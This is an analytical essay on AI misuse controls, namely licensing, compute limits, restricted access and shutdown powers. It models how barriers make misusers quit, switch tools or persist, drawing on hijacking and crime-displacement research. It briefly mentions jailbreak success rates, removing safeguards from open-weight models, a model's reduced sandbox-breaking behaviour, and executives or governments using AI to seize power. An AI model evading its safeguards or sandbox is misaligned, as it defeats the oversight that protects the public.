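# Whether security measures against AI misuse concentrate control and change misuse incentives

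## The controls and the people they are meant to stop

Governments and AI companies restrict some AI systems because the abilities that help a security engineer or a biologist can also help someone who wants to break into a hospital's network or build a weapon. Their controls take four main forms: licences to develop or release a model, limits on the chips and computing power behind it, access for approved users only, and powers to shut a model down. Each control hinders outsiders, meaning people without authorised access to a dangerous capability, and gives somebody, the controller, the authority to decide who gets access.

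In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a single model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but organisations must apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable blocks requests to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), and a different Anthropic model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Someone who wanted an exploit for a crime might drop the plan, turn to another company's model, or download a model and run it themselves. Anthropic also decides which organisations can use Mythos. How much the block improves safety depends on how many people give up, how many go elsewhere, and how Anthropic uses its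 control over access.

### Basic terms

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause serious harm. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define it as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They concede that the word is political. The US government restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022 partly to prevent domestic surveillance that it considered misuse, though the Chinese officials who run that surveillance presumably consider it policing.

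Researchers usually separate misuse from misalignment, in which a system causes harm against its operators' wishes. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues for dropping the distinction because, as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly consist of telling it to act on its own, which looks much like misalignment. The distinction is still useful for controls over people, because a licence or an identity check works by influencing people's choices.

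Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power, chiefly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. The largest training runs probably exceeded 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to an estimate reported by Inside Privacy. Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model's parameters, or weights. Many developers keep their models closed, holding the weights on their own servers, where they can watch for abuse and cut users off. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says such models come with "no undo button", meaning that their release cannot be reversed. Open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by less than a year in late 2025, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety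 Report* (2025), an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

A safeguard is any measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or running a separate filter over what users type. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. The 2025 update reported that sophisticated attackers still got through about half the time when they had ten attempts. By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak for an earlier Fable model, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). These results are compatible, since an attacker may get a single request past a filter without finding a technique that works on everything. With an open-weight model, the attacker may not need a jailbreak. Anderljung and Hazell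 mention an early image generator whose safety filter users could remove by deleting a few lines of code.

### Four kinds of control

Before a frontier model can do harm, manufacturers make chips, a developer trains the model on them and releases it, and a user prompts it and acts on the answer. The controls apply at different points in this process.

Limits on compute take effect before other controls. Governments restrict exports of advanced chips, and cloud companies can check who rents large amounts of computing power and why. These limits don't affect people who need little compute, such as the two researchers who in 2021 used a small drug-discovery model on a 2015 laptop to list more than 40,000 candidate toxins in a few hours.

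A licensing rule requires a developer to get permission before training, releasing or exporting a model, and the authority can refuse or revoke that permission. The White House executive order that CyberScoop described in June 2026 does not require permission. It lets companies choose whether to share a model with the government during the 30 days before its release.

Under restricted access, the developer limits use of a model, or of its riskiest abilities, to users it has approved, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

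Shutdown powers are the last control to apply, once a model is in service. They combine legal authority with technical means so that an official can make a developer limit or disable the model. They cannot recall copies people have already downloaded, which is one reason *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of released weights as irreversible.

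### Who misuses AI

How a would-be misuser responds to these barriers depends on motive, resources and patience. Opportunists have few resources and little patience. They act out of curiosity, spite or the hope of easy money, and mostly use whatever tools are easy to get. Those now include ready-made AI tools, sold on underground marketplaces, that lower the skill an attack requires, as reported in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. British ministers warned businesses in April 2026 that AI could reproduce abilities once confined to a small pool of highly skilled criminals, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*.

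Criminal groups seek profit and can pay for tools and wait for a return, so a barrier changes their costs more than their aims. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in 2025 that only highly capable states would soon exploit AI fully in advanced cyber operations, and that most other groups would almost certainly use or repurpose commercial and open models. In November 2026 the NCSC said attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

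Terrorist groups may spend years on a plan that earns nothing. They tend to lack skill and materials. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, made a serious effort to produce biological weapons and failed. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), observes that many kinds of actor carry out cyberattacks, whereas chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks are very rare, because an attacker must also obtain materials, manufacture the weapon and distribute it undetected. Barak thinks biological weapons may be the ones for which missing information is the greatest obstacle. If so, withholding an AI model's help could matter most for those weapons.

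States have money and patience, and some can train their own models, though they don't always do so. Russian cyber actors have adapted and retrained open models for intelligence work instead of developing their own from scratch, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. States also have different aims from criminals. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that the UK and EU member states blamed Russia's security service for a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid that could have left 500,000 people without power had it succeeded.

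Insiders and officeholders do not have to pass an AI company's checks on customers, so they do not need to find another tool when the company tightens those checks. An insider, such as an engineer at the company, has legitimate access and could use it for theft or private purposes. Officeholders, who include ministers, agency heads and company executives, can set the rules for access or make exceptions to them. An insider may act for money, revenge or conviction, while an officeholder may want to stay in power.

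### Weak actors and powerful ones

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in a forum comment that people use "AI misuse" to mean two quite different threats. The first is that weak actors gain the ability to do enormous damage, as when AI helps a terrorist group make a weapon it could not have made alone. Shlegeris adds that this ability has to favour attack over defence, since otherwise the same AI would help everyone else protect themselves. The second threat is that people who are already powerful gain far more power over everyone else. A head of government might use AI to stage a coup from within, or to monitor a population on a scale no regime has yet managed, and the chief executive of an AI company might use the company's model to seize power.

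The remedies differ too. Against weak actors, a developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests or remove dangerous knowledge from the training data. Neither step stops an executive who can order staff to turn the refusals off, or a government that takes over the model. For those cases, Shlegeris recommends security against insiders, and transparency so that a small group cannot gather power unnoticed.

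The two sets of remedies overlap somewhat. An executive plotting a coup would probably need a version of the model without refusals, and a company can require several people's approval before anyone uses that version. Reliable refusals in the ordinary model would then hinder the plotter, but they would do little about everyday abuses of office, such as closer surveillance of dissidents.

A measure against weak actors can also strengthen powerful ones. If a developer cuts the number of organisations that can use a model that finds software flaws from ten thousand to two hundred, fewer criminals can reach it. But the two hundred also gain an advantage over everyone else, including the journalists and courts that might have used the model to check on them, and whoever chooses the two hundred decides who gets that advantage. Barak describes this as a tension between control and distribution,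 because the risk of catastrophic misuse is a reason to keep frontier models among trusted parties, while the risk of concentrated power is a reason to spread them. Barak favours narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks, and wants oversight bodies, the press and ordinary citizens to have strong models of their own. An analysis by the Center on Long-Term Risk likewise found that many misuse risks seem to call for contradictory approaches.

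Anthropic's releases in 2026 contain parts of this mechanism. In September the company offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations and was coordinating with the US government on wider access, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, so a government had some say in who else could have it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* had already warned of a widening gap between haves and have-nots in cybersecurity. Some safeguards also affected competitors. The June version of Fable did not respond to prompts about distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, and it gave degraded answers about building cutting-edge AI, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*. Anthropic says it resists distillation because someone could release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. That risk may well be real, and the restriction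 may also protect Anthropic's commercial lead.

None of this is evidence that anyone abused the arrangement. Anthropic also relaxed the tightest restrictions quickly. It went from allowing a handful of organisations to use a model of this class to releasing a public version in less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But the public version came with safeguards, so the approved users kept abilities that others lacked.

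### When a restriction is worth its cost

Restrictions also hinder people who mean no harm. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they judge interventions by where they fall on a "Misuse Chain", in which an actor acquires the necessary capabilities, uses them and causes harm, and may then face consequences. Society can restrict the capability, limit the damage (a platform can take down a fake image, for instance), or punish the offender and help the victim. Other things equal, Anderljung and Hazell prefer to intervene later, because more is known by then. A question about how to break into a network may come from a thief or from the network's security team, and the model's developer often cannot tell which. The four controls all apply at the capability stage, when intentions are hardest to judge.

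Anderljung and Hazell argue in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that restricting capabilities is most warranted when some or all of three conditions hold: the potential harm is especially large, later measures do too little on their own, and the restriction can target misuse without affecting much legitimate use. Nuclear weapons meet the first two so clearly that states try to keep the capability itself from spreading. Toxin prediction comes fairly close, and there they support filtered access with an approval process for legitimate scientists, though they suspect that controls on chemical synthesis matter more. Spear phishing, fraud by messages tailored to one recipient, is a poor candidate for outright blocking because a filter can hardly distinguish such a message from a marketing email. For this they suggest logging suspicious requests and investigating users who keep making them.

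They also give a formula:

Trade-off = (total harm from misuse ÷ total value of use) × (share of harm prevented ÷ share of use value lost)

The first bracket is the value ratio and the second is the targetedness ratio. (Their verbal definition of targetedness inverts the fraction, but their equation and later use of the term follow this version.) Multiplying the brackets cancels the totals and leaves the harm prevented divided by the value lost, so a result above 1 favours the restriction. If a model's legitimate uses are worth 100 units and its misuse does 20 units of harm, the value ratio is 0.2. A filter that prevents half the harm and loses 5% of the value has a targetedness ratio of 10. The result is 2, because the filter prevents 10 units of harm and loses 5 units of value.

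The available figures mainly measure the burden on legitimate users. In June 2026, Fable's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Help Net Security reported that early testing of the November version recorded about 55% fewer blocks than its predecessor, and Anthropic says the protection is just as robust. If so, the safeguards have become much better targeted. But these are Anthropic's own counts, and they don't measure how much harm the blocks prevented.

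Restricting access also prevents some protective uses. Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability available to only 200 organisations hardly helps the industry, because defenders need to examine their own systems as fast as attackers do. Boehm's firm sells security products, but the point holds regardless, because attackers can still find any flaw that defenders miss. Anderljung and Hazell raise a similar worry about academics, who cannot scrutinise frontier models without access to them.

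The formula's result also depends on displacement, which occurs when a blocked misuser moves to another tool or target. If half the harm that the filter prevents occurs through another model instead, the benefit in the example falls from 10 units to 5 and the restriction only breaks even. A restriction may still be worthwhile if delaying misuse is valuable. Barak expects progress in open models to eventually defeat attempts to block dangerous biological and chemical advice, but defends refusals as a way to buy time for better detection, vaccines and protective equipment. The formula leaves out the power that a restriction gives to whoever controls it.

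## How a barrier changes a misuser's choice

The filter in the earlier example broke even only when half the harm it prevented came back through another model. How much harm moves depends on what people do when a barrier stops them, which economists treat as a choice between options. Becker (1974) proposed in *Crime and Punishment* that a person commits an offence when its expected value exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. This view explains offending by differences in people's benefits and costs, without assuming that offenders have a special psychology.

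For someone who is thinking of misusing AI, each option has a value V:

V = pB − c − s

Here p is the chance of success, B is what success is worth to the attacker, c is the cost in money, time and effort, and s is the expected punishment. B can be money, revenge or service to a cause, measured on the same scale as the costs. The attacker takes the option with the highest V and abstains if every V is negative, so zero stands for the value of doing something else. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) uses almost the same rule for car thieves, who steal if the buyer's payment, multiplied by the chance of delivering the car, covers the effort and the expected loss from jail.

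Denial lowers the chance that misuse succeeds (p) or raises the effort and expense it takes (c), as when a model refuses to write exploits. Punishment raises the penalty a misuser can expect (s), as when a company logs requests and investigators can trace them to a person. Many measures do both. A tracking device in a car, for example, makes a thief less likely to deliver the stolen car and more likely to go to jail. But attackers who expect to die, or whose own government protects them, expect almost no punishment whatever the law provides, while a refusal still hinders them.

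Expected punishment is the chance of conviction multiplied by the penalty. For someone indifferent to risk, doubling either has the same effect. Becker shows that people who like risk respond more to a percentage rise in the chance of conviction than to an equal rise in the penalty, and cites estimates from US state data suggesting that offenders usually behave this way. If AI misusers do too, better tracing would deter more of them than longer sentences would.

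### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. An attack with a frontier model has p = 0.5 and c + s = 30, so V = 0.5B − 30. An attack with an open-weight model has p = 0.3 and c + s = 20, so V = 0.3B − 20. The frontier model is worth using when B is above 60, and its V is higher than the open-weight model's for every B in that range. At first, then, everyone with B above 60 attacks with the frontier model.

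Now suppose a control adds 20 to the cost of using the frontier model, which lowers its value to 0.5B − 50. People with B between 60 and about 67 quit, because both options now have negative value. Those between 67 and 150 switch to the open-weight model. Those above 150 stay with the frontier model, since an extra 0.2 chance of success is worth more to them than the extra 30 in costs. Switching lowers a person's chance of success by 40%, from 0.5 to 0.3.

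Suppose that 1,000 people have values of B spread evenly from 60 to 160 and that each makes one attempt. Before the control, 500 attacks succeed. Afterwards, about 67 people quit, 833 switch and 100 persist, and the number of successful attacks falls by 40% to 300. Counting only the 7% who quit would therefore badly understate the control's effect.

Without the weaker open-weight model, everyone with B below 100 would have quit, while those with B between 100 and 150 would have put up with the barrier and kept using the stronger tool. Its availability therefore keeps some people attacking but makes others less effective. With this spread of motives, the two effects cancel exactly, and 300 attacks succeed with or without the open-weight model.

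A penalty for the attack itself, by contrast, applies whichever model the attacker used. If it adds 20 to both options, nobody has a reason to switch. People with B below 100 quit, and the rest keep using the frontier model. Again 300 attacks succeed, but none of the remaining harm comes through a substitute.

### What decides the outcome

The quality of the next-best option matters a great deal. In the table, only the open-weight model changes, while the frontier model and the control stay as they were. In every row, all attackers start with the frontier model.

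| Open-weight model | Quit | Switch | Persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1, c + s = 20 | B from 60 to 100 | nobody | B above 100 |
| p = 0.3, c + s = 20 | B from 60 to 67 | B from 67 to 150 | B above 150 |
| p = 0.4, c + s = 24 | nobody | B from 60 to 260 | B above 260 |

With the best of these substitutes nobody quits, and a switcher's chance of success falls by only a fifth.

A blocked person's options also improve with time, as other developers catch up or someone steals or copies the model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the wait for an adequate substitute. Each group finds one at a constant yearly rate λ, so its chance of still lacking one after t years is e^(−λt). Multiplying that chance by the model's usefulness to the group gives the capability that withholding still denies them. Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, which implies an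 average wait of just over a year. After two years, withholding would deny them only about 15% of the capability. Opportunists have a rate near zero, so withholding would keep denying them nearly all of it.

A restriction also delays defenders, and if adversaries find substitutes faster, they have the capability for longer than defenders do. That alone doesn't justify release. In one of Commey's cases, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them, so after a year release would still help adversaries slightly more than defenders (0.68 against 0.61). Commey also compared four release policies under thousands of combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model under control came out best in 8% of the combinations when the inputs varied within narrow ranges and in 32% when the ranges were wide, so the ranking depends heavily on the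 analyst's assumptions.

The spread of motives can matter as much as the substitute. If all 1,000 people in the example had values of B between 60 and 70, two-thirds would quit and successes would fall from 500 to 100. If all of them had values above 150, the control would make their attacks more expensive but prevent none. This is why a safeguard that experts can remove may still be worth having. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model, and the concern is highly motivated actors. In Commey's model, removable safeguards do nothing against sophisticated adversaries but deter some opportunists. They are worthwhile if that benefit outweighs the harm from hindering defenders, after accounting for any difference in other benefits and irreversible losses.

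Finally, the substitute may do more or less harm than the original. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, warns that protecting some targets could push terrorists towards attacks that are harder to carry out but more lethal. By contrast, *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* points out that the same crime hurts some victims much more than others, and that the people it would hurt most tend to take more precautions, so shifting it to someone else may reduce the total harm.

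A measure of a control's net effect has to count the harm that moves:

Net harm prevented = Q × p₁H₁ + W × (p₁H₁ − p₂H₂) + R × (p₁ − p₁′)H₁

Q, W and R are the numbers of people who quit, switch and persist. H₁ is the average harm from a successful attack with the restricted model, and H₂ is the average harm from one with the substitute. The persisters' chance of success is p₁ before the control and p₁′ after it. In the example the control raises only costs, so the last term is zero. If every success does one unit of harm, the control prevents about 200 units, about 33 from quitters and 167 from switchers. If a success with the substitute does 1.8 times as much harm as one with the restricted model, the control prevents no harm on net, and above that ratio it increases harm. The harm prevented in Anderljung and Hazell's trade-off should be this net figure.

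### Defending several targets at once

Terrorism researchers apply the same reasoning to methods of attack. A barrier to one method makes its substitutes relatively more attractive, which can displace attacks to them. But some methods are complements, meaning that attackers use them together, and a barrier to one reduces the use of both. For example, a fraudster who needs both a text generator and a voice cloner for a scheme may abandon it after losing either. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) reports strong evidence of both substitutes and complements in transnational attacks between 1968 and 1988.

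The attackers in these examples adjust while the defender stands still. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, lets both sides adjust. In the two-target version that Sandler and Siqueira (2008), in *Games and Terrorism*, set out, a government divides a fixed budget D between two sites. Let a₁ and a₂ be the probabilities that the attacker strikes each site, L₁ and L₂ the government's losses from a success, and v₁ and v₂ the chances that an attack succeeds, which fall as spending d₁ and d₂ rises. The government chooses its spending to minimise

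a₁L₁v₁(d₁) + a₂L₂v₂(D − d₁)

If the attack probabilities never changed, it would spend until the last dollar reduced expected loss equally at both sites. But the attacker picks those probabilities, to maximise

a₁G₁v₁(d₁) + a₂G₂v₂(d₂)

where G₁ and G₂ are the attacker's gains. Every dollar spent at one site therefore makes the other relatively more tempting, and a government that ignores this can concentrate too much of its budget in one place.

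In an invented example, a successful attack is worth 100 to the attacker at site 1 and 60 at site 2. An attack on an undefended site always succeeds. The government has ten units of defence, and each unit cuts the chance of success at the site where it is placed by five percentage points. If the government puts all ten units at site 1, an attack there has an expected value of 50, so the attacker goes to site 2 and gets 60. The split that leaves the attacker with least is 8.75 units at site 1 and 1.25 at site 2, which makes the expected value 56.25 at both. Extra defence at the most attractive target lowers the attacker's expected gain only until the next target is equally attractive. After that, the government has to strengthen both.

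A defender with many similar targets can spend only a little on each. Bier finds that when a defender cannot tell which of a very large number of equal targets an attacker prefers, the best policy is to defend none of them individually. Powell therefore also considers border defence and intelligence, which protect every site at once. The AI equivalent would be a measure that hinders an attack regardless of which AI model helped plan it, such as the controls on chemical synthesis that Anderljung and Hazell favour. The comparison is fair because, as Bier notes, the "targets" in such a model of defence can also be different types of attack.

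Bier adds an opportunity cost K, which is what the attacker gives up by attacking, including expected losses from retaliation. The attacker goes ahead only if the attack's expected value exceeds K. Extra protection can therefore deter some attackers entirely, whereas without K it only moves the attack to another target, possibly one where it does less damage. When there are too many targets to harden, Bier suggests that raising K may achieve more than protecting them one by one.

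A target can therefore be too secure. Beyond some point, protecting a minor target further pushes attackers towards a more valuable one, and the defender would do better not to spend the money. Bier imagines a costly technology that makes buildings of more than 100 storeys invulnerable. If terrorists attacked 99-storey buildings instead, the owners of the tallest towers would benefit but the public would gain very little.

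Separate defenders have little reason to care where a deterred misuser goes next. An AI company whose safeguards send a criminal to a competitor has solved its own problem. In Bier's model, independent defenders who ignore each other's losses enter a security race and together spend too much, while a single defender responsible for every target does better. (Computer viruses are an exception. Protecting one machine also protects others, so owners tend to spend too little.) Taken alone, this result favours putting control over AI safeguards in one place. But it assumes that the central defender wants to minimise everyone's losses, and Bier's account of US security grants gives some reason for doubt. Congress guaranteed every state 0.75% of the terrorism-preparedness money, whatever its risk.

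### Offenders who do not fit the model

Becker's approach assumes that people respond to changes in costs and benefits, though not that they have perfect knowledge or calculate rapidly. Impulsive offenders respond to some changes more than others. Someone acting out of spite probably thinks little about a prison sentence next year and a lot about a refusal on the screen, and is unlikely to compare alternatives. Denial should therefore work better on impulsive people than the model predicts, and punishment should work worse. Since a defender rarely knows which kind of attacker to expect, Shan and Zhuang (2013) model a government that divides its defences without knowing whether the terrorist is strategic.

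Attachment to a method also limits switching. *Understanding Crime Displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) analyses displacement through "choice-structuring properties", the opportunities, costs and benefits specific to each kind of crime. An offender who likes one kind for its low risk or easy technique won't necessarily take up another that lacks them. In the worked example, suppose that learning to run an open-weight model adds 10 to a newcomer's costs. Nobody then switches. People with B between 60 and 100 quit, and the rest stay with the frontier model. Professionals also don't have to make up what they lose. Bank robbers have no fixed income to reach, according to POP Center's *Step 12*, and may simply rob less when robbery becomes difficult. Some computer hackers, however, enjoy breaking the most secure systems, so protection raises B for them, and Bier leaves them out of the model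 for that reason.

Offenders act on what they believe about p, c and s, and those beliefs may be wrong. In the example, nobody switches to the open-weight model if people think it works only one time in five. If they think it is as good as the frontier model, more of them switch than would if they knew how often it really works, and they fail more often than they expected.

Mistakes like these don't last if people learn from failure and from each other. A learning cost of 10 falls to almost nothing once someone packages the tool for beginners, and the people who quit can then come back. Attackers may also try harder. Zhuang and Bier (2007) treat effort as part of the attacker's choice, and Sandler and Siqueira report that in such models stronger defences can provoke more effort, up to a limit, as in an arms race. Many groups can also learn at once, for example from a leak that equips them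 all on the same day, but Commey excludes this by assuming constant, independent rates. A control may therefore look most effective in its first months, before anyone has adapted.

### Visible and hidden defences

Whether attackers can see a defence affects where they go. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, contrasts iron bars on a window with a safe inside the house. Bars send the thief to a neighbour, which Shavell calls diversion. A thief can't see the safe from the street, so it diverts nobody and only reduces what a thief can take. But if thieves learn from experience that many houses have safes, burglary pays less everywhere and some give it up. Each householder gains little from this general deterrence, so people acting alone buy fewer safes than would be best for the group. The same car tracker had opposite effects in the United States and Mexico, which Gonzalez-Navarro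 attributes to whether thieves could tell which cars had it.

The same arithmetic applies to AI services. Take two equally capable models that different companies run on their own servers, each with p = 0.5 and c + s = 30. One company introduces checks that add 20 to a misuser's expected punishment. If everyone knows which company it is, all 1,000 attackers use the other model and 500 attacks still succeed. If attackers know only that one of the two companies has the checks, the expected punishment for using either model rises by 10. Attackers with B below 80 then give up, and successful attacks fall to 400. The companies can announce that one of them has the checks without saying which. This cannot work for an open-weight model that attackers run on their own computers, because no company monitors its use there.

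Bier reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a defender should make its defences public. Bier's defender is responsible for all the targets, so it wants attackers to see that the valuable ones are well protected and choose something less important. A householder's bars, by contrast, may only move a burglary next door. Publicity therefore makes sense when the likely substitute does less harm, and concealment makes sense when the substitute does about as much harm.

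Visible spending on security can also reveal weaknesses. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, considers a defender who alone knows which sites are weak. Extra protection for a weak site reduces the loss from an attack, but the attacker may infer from it that the site was weak. An AI company that suddenly tightens restrictions on one category of request has the same problem, because the change suggests to outsiders where its model could help them most.

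## What earlier security measures did to hijackers, burglars and drug makers

Only observation can show how many people quit, switch or persist when faced with a security measure, and the longest records cover measures much older than AI safeguards. Researchers have studied airport screening, local crime prevention and controls on drug-making chemicals for decades, and some also checked whether the harm moved elsewhere.

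### Hijackers

Between 1968 and 1972, hijackers seized or tried to seize 124 US airliners. Hijackers made one attempt in 1973 and ten in the next three years. The drop coincided with a rule, effective 5 January 1973, that required US airlines to search all passengers and hand luggage electronically for weapons. Landes (1978) tried to estimate how much of the drop the searches explained in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*.

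Landes related the number of hijackings in each quarter to the chance of capture, the chance that a captured hijacker went to prison, and the length of sentences. Hijackings fell as each of these rose. Landes then used the pattern up to the end of 1972 to forecast what would have happened without the searches and with no further rise in the chance of capture. The forecast was 41 to 60 hijackings on top of the 11 that took place. (The paper's summary gives an upper figure of 67, but its cost estimates use 60.)

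Because hijacking also declined abroad, Landes tested whether it had gone out of fashion by adding foreign hijackings to the equations as a measure of the fad. Halving that measure in the peak years would have meant 15–19% fewer US hijackings, whereas raising the average chance of capture from 0.45 to 0.8 would have meant 55–63% fewer. US capture rates and sentences also had no significant effect on hijackings in other countries, as one would expect if they had deterred people in the United States.

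The decision model explains most of this. The searches lowered the chance of success on every US airline, so a hijacker gained nothing by choosing another carrier. Expected punishment also rose in February 1973, when Cuba, long the favourite destination, agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial. People who wanted a free trip to Havana also had few alternatives to hijacking.

Landes estimated that the searches cost between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking they deterred, in 1974 dollars and without counting passengers' time. At 26 cents a passenger, they were worth the expense only if being hijacked was as bad for the average victim as losing between $77,000 and $219,000.

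Landes's forecast treats all hijackers alike. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, separated terrorists, who hijacked for political, economic, religious or social ends, from everyone else. They collected data on 1,101 attempts worldwide and modelled 826 of them, from 1947 to 1985, to estimate how each policy changed the rate of new attempts. Their coefficients imply that non-terrorist attempts became about 63% less frequent after the measures of early 1973. Terrorist attempts became about 47% less frequent, but that result was not statistically significant.

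Dugan and colleagues had only 123 terrorist cases, too few to support their conclusion that the measures had no impact on terrorist hijackings. Their estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of three-quarters to a rise of about a sixth. The difference between the two groups could easily be chance (the z-score is 0.78, and researchers usually look for about 2). They also could not separate the effect of the metal detectors from the effects of the Cuban agreement and a rule putting police officers at checkpoints, because all three began within about a month.

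Their data also show that a hijacker's chance of success on flights leaving US airports fell from 0.30 to 0.05 after the 1973 measures, a benefit that a count of attempts doesn't measure. The people who still tried therefore did less harm and inspired fewer imitators. Attempts came faster after a cluster of successful hijackings but not after a cluster of attempts in general. Dugan and colleagues cite Holden's 1986 estimate that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States prompted two more attempts on average, while failures prompted none.

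Enders and Sandler examined whether would-be hijackers turned to other kinds of attack instead. They modeled quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks using a vector autoregression, in which the number of attacks of each kind depends on recent numbers of every kind, and tested whether the counts shifted when a policy began. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and diplomatic incidents fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers hold hostages in a building, rose.

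Terrorists who take hostages for publicity can get it from a kidnapping without passing through an airport, so they had a close substitute for hijacking, but kidnapping was useless to someone who wanted to reach Cuba. The finding fits poorly with the conclusion that terrorists ignored the detectors, since people who kept hijacking at the old rate would not have needed a substitute. The two papers would be consistent if terrorist hijackings really fell by about half, as Dugan and colleagues' central estimate implies.

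Sandler told NSF, the US science funding agency, that when terrorists bypassed protected facilities and attacked people instead, recorded incidents may have fallen while casualties rose. The evidence on all of this is thin. A research summary from Public Safety Canada reports that metal detectors reduce hijackings and may push terrorists towards other attacks, but also that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures.

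Airport screening had an advantage over AI safeguards because every passenger on a US airliner had to pass a checkpoint, whereas a filter on one company's model covers only that model. Open models also become better substitutes for closed ones each year, while kidnapping did not become a steadily better substitute for hijacking. The number of attempts is a poor guide to harm when one success can be catastrophic. Under the definition that Dugan and colleagues took from the US aviation regulator, the hijackings of 11 September 2001 count as failures because the hijackers never reached a destination.

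### Burglars and other local offenders

There is far more evidence on ordinary crime. Situational crime prevention tries to make offences harder, riskier or less rewarding in a particular setting, for example with better locks, cameras or identity checks. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such projects, which contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved or the benefits had spread. They found displacement in 26% of the observations and diffusion of benefits, meaning a fall in offences that the project did not cover, in 27%.

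Criminologists often cite these two figures as evidence that displacement is the exception and that benefits spread as often as crime is displaced. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, also breaks displacement down by type, and those results are less reassuring for AI.

| What could change | Times examined | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
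| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

Two-thirds of the diffusion was geographical, as when burglary also falls in the streets next to a protected estate. Excluding the first row, displacement appears in 28% of the examinations and diffusion in 17%. Moving from a blocked AI model to another is a change of method. The evidence on changes of method consists of 49 examinations, with displacement in 11 and diffusion in six.

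The percentages also describe how often evaluators saw any displacement, not the share of crime that moved. Guerette and Bowers had usable data on that share from only 13 studies. When crime moved to nearby places in those studies, the amount tended to be smaller than the reduction the project had achieved, so the projects still tended to reduce crime overall.

Both figures could be too low or too high. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, the reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many of the underlying studies were too weakly designed to support a confident finding. Offenders may also move to a district where the evaluator has no data, or to offences that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud.

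Later reviews mostly confirm the result for places. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, found displacement "far from inevitable" when police focused on particular areas, and thought diffusion of benefits was more likely. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* also did not find displacement to be common in 43 studies of medium-sized and large areas, which may be less likely than studies of a few streets to miss crime that moves farther away. These reviews add little about changes in offenders' methods.

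Most local offenders stay put because moving takes more effort than the crime is worth to them. A casual shoplifter who can no longer steal at the corner shop won't cross town to do it. Offenders also find it hard to judge the risks of an unfamiliar place or target. After a crackdown on street prostitution in London, many of the women gave up the trade, which they had entered only because it was easy money. When Sweden introduced new identification procedures for cheques, cheque fraud fell sharply, and researchers found no shift to the crimes that fraudsters might have turned to instead. The Swedish procedures are probably the closest parallel in the crime literature to an identity check on the users of an AI model.

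A security measure also protects targets it doesn't cover when offenders overestimate its reach. A burglar who hears that some houses on an estate have new alarms may avoid the whole estate. Hidden safes deter thieves from houses without one for the same reason.

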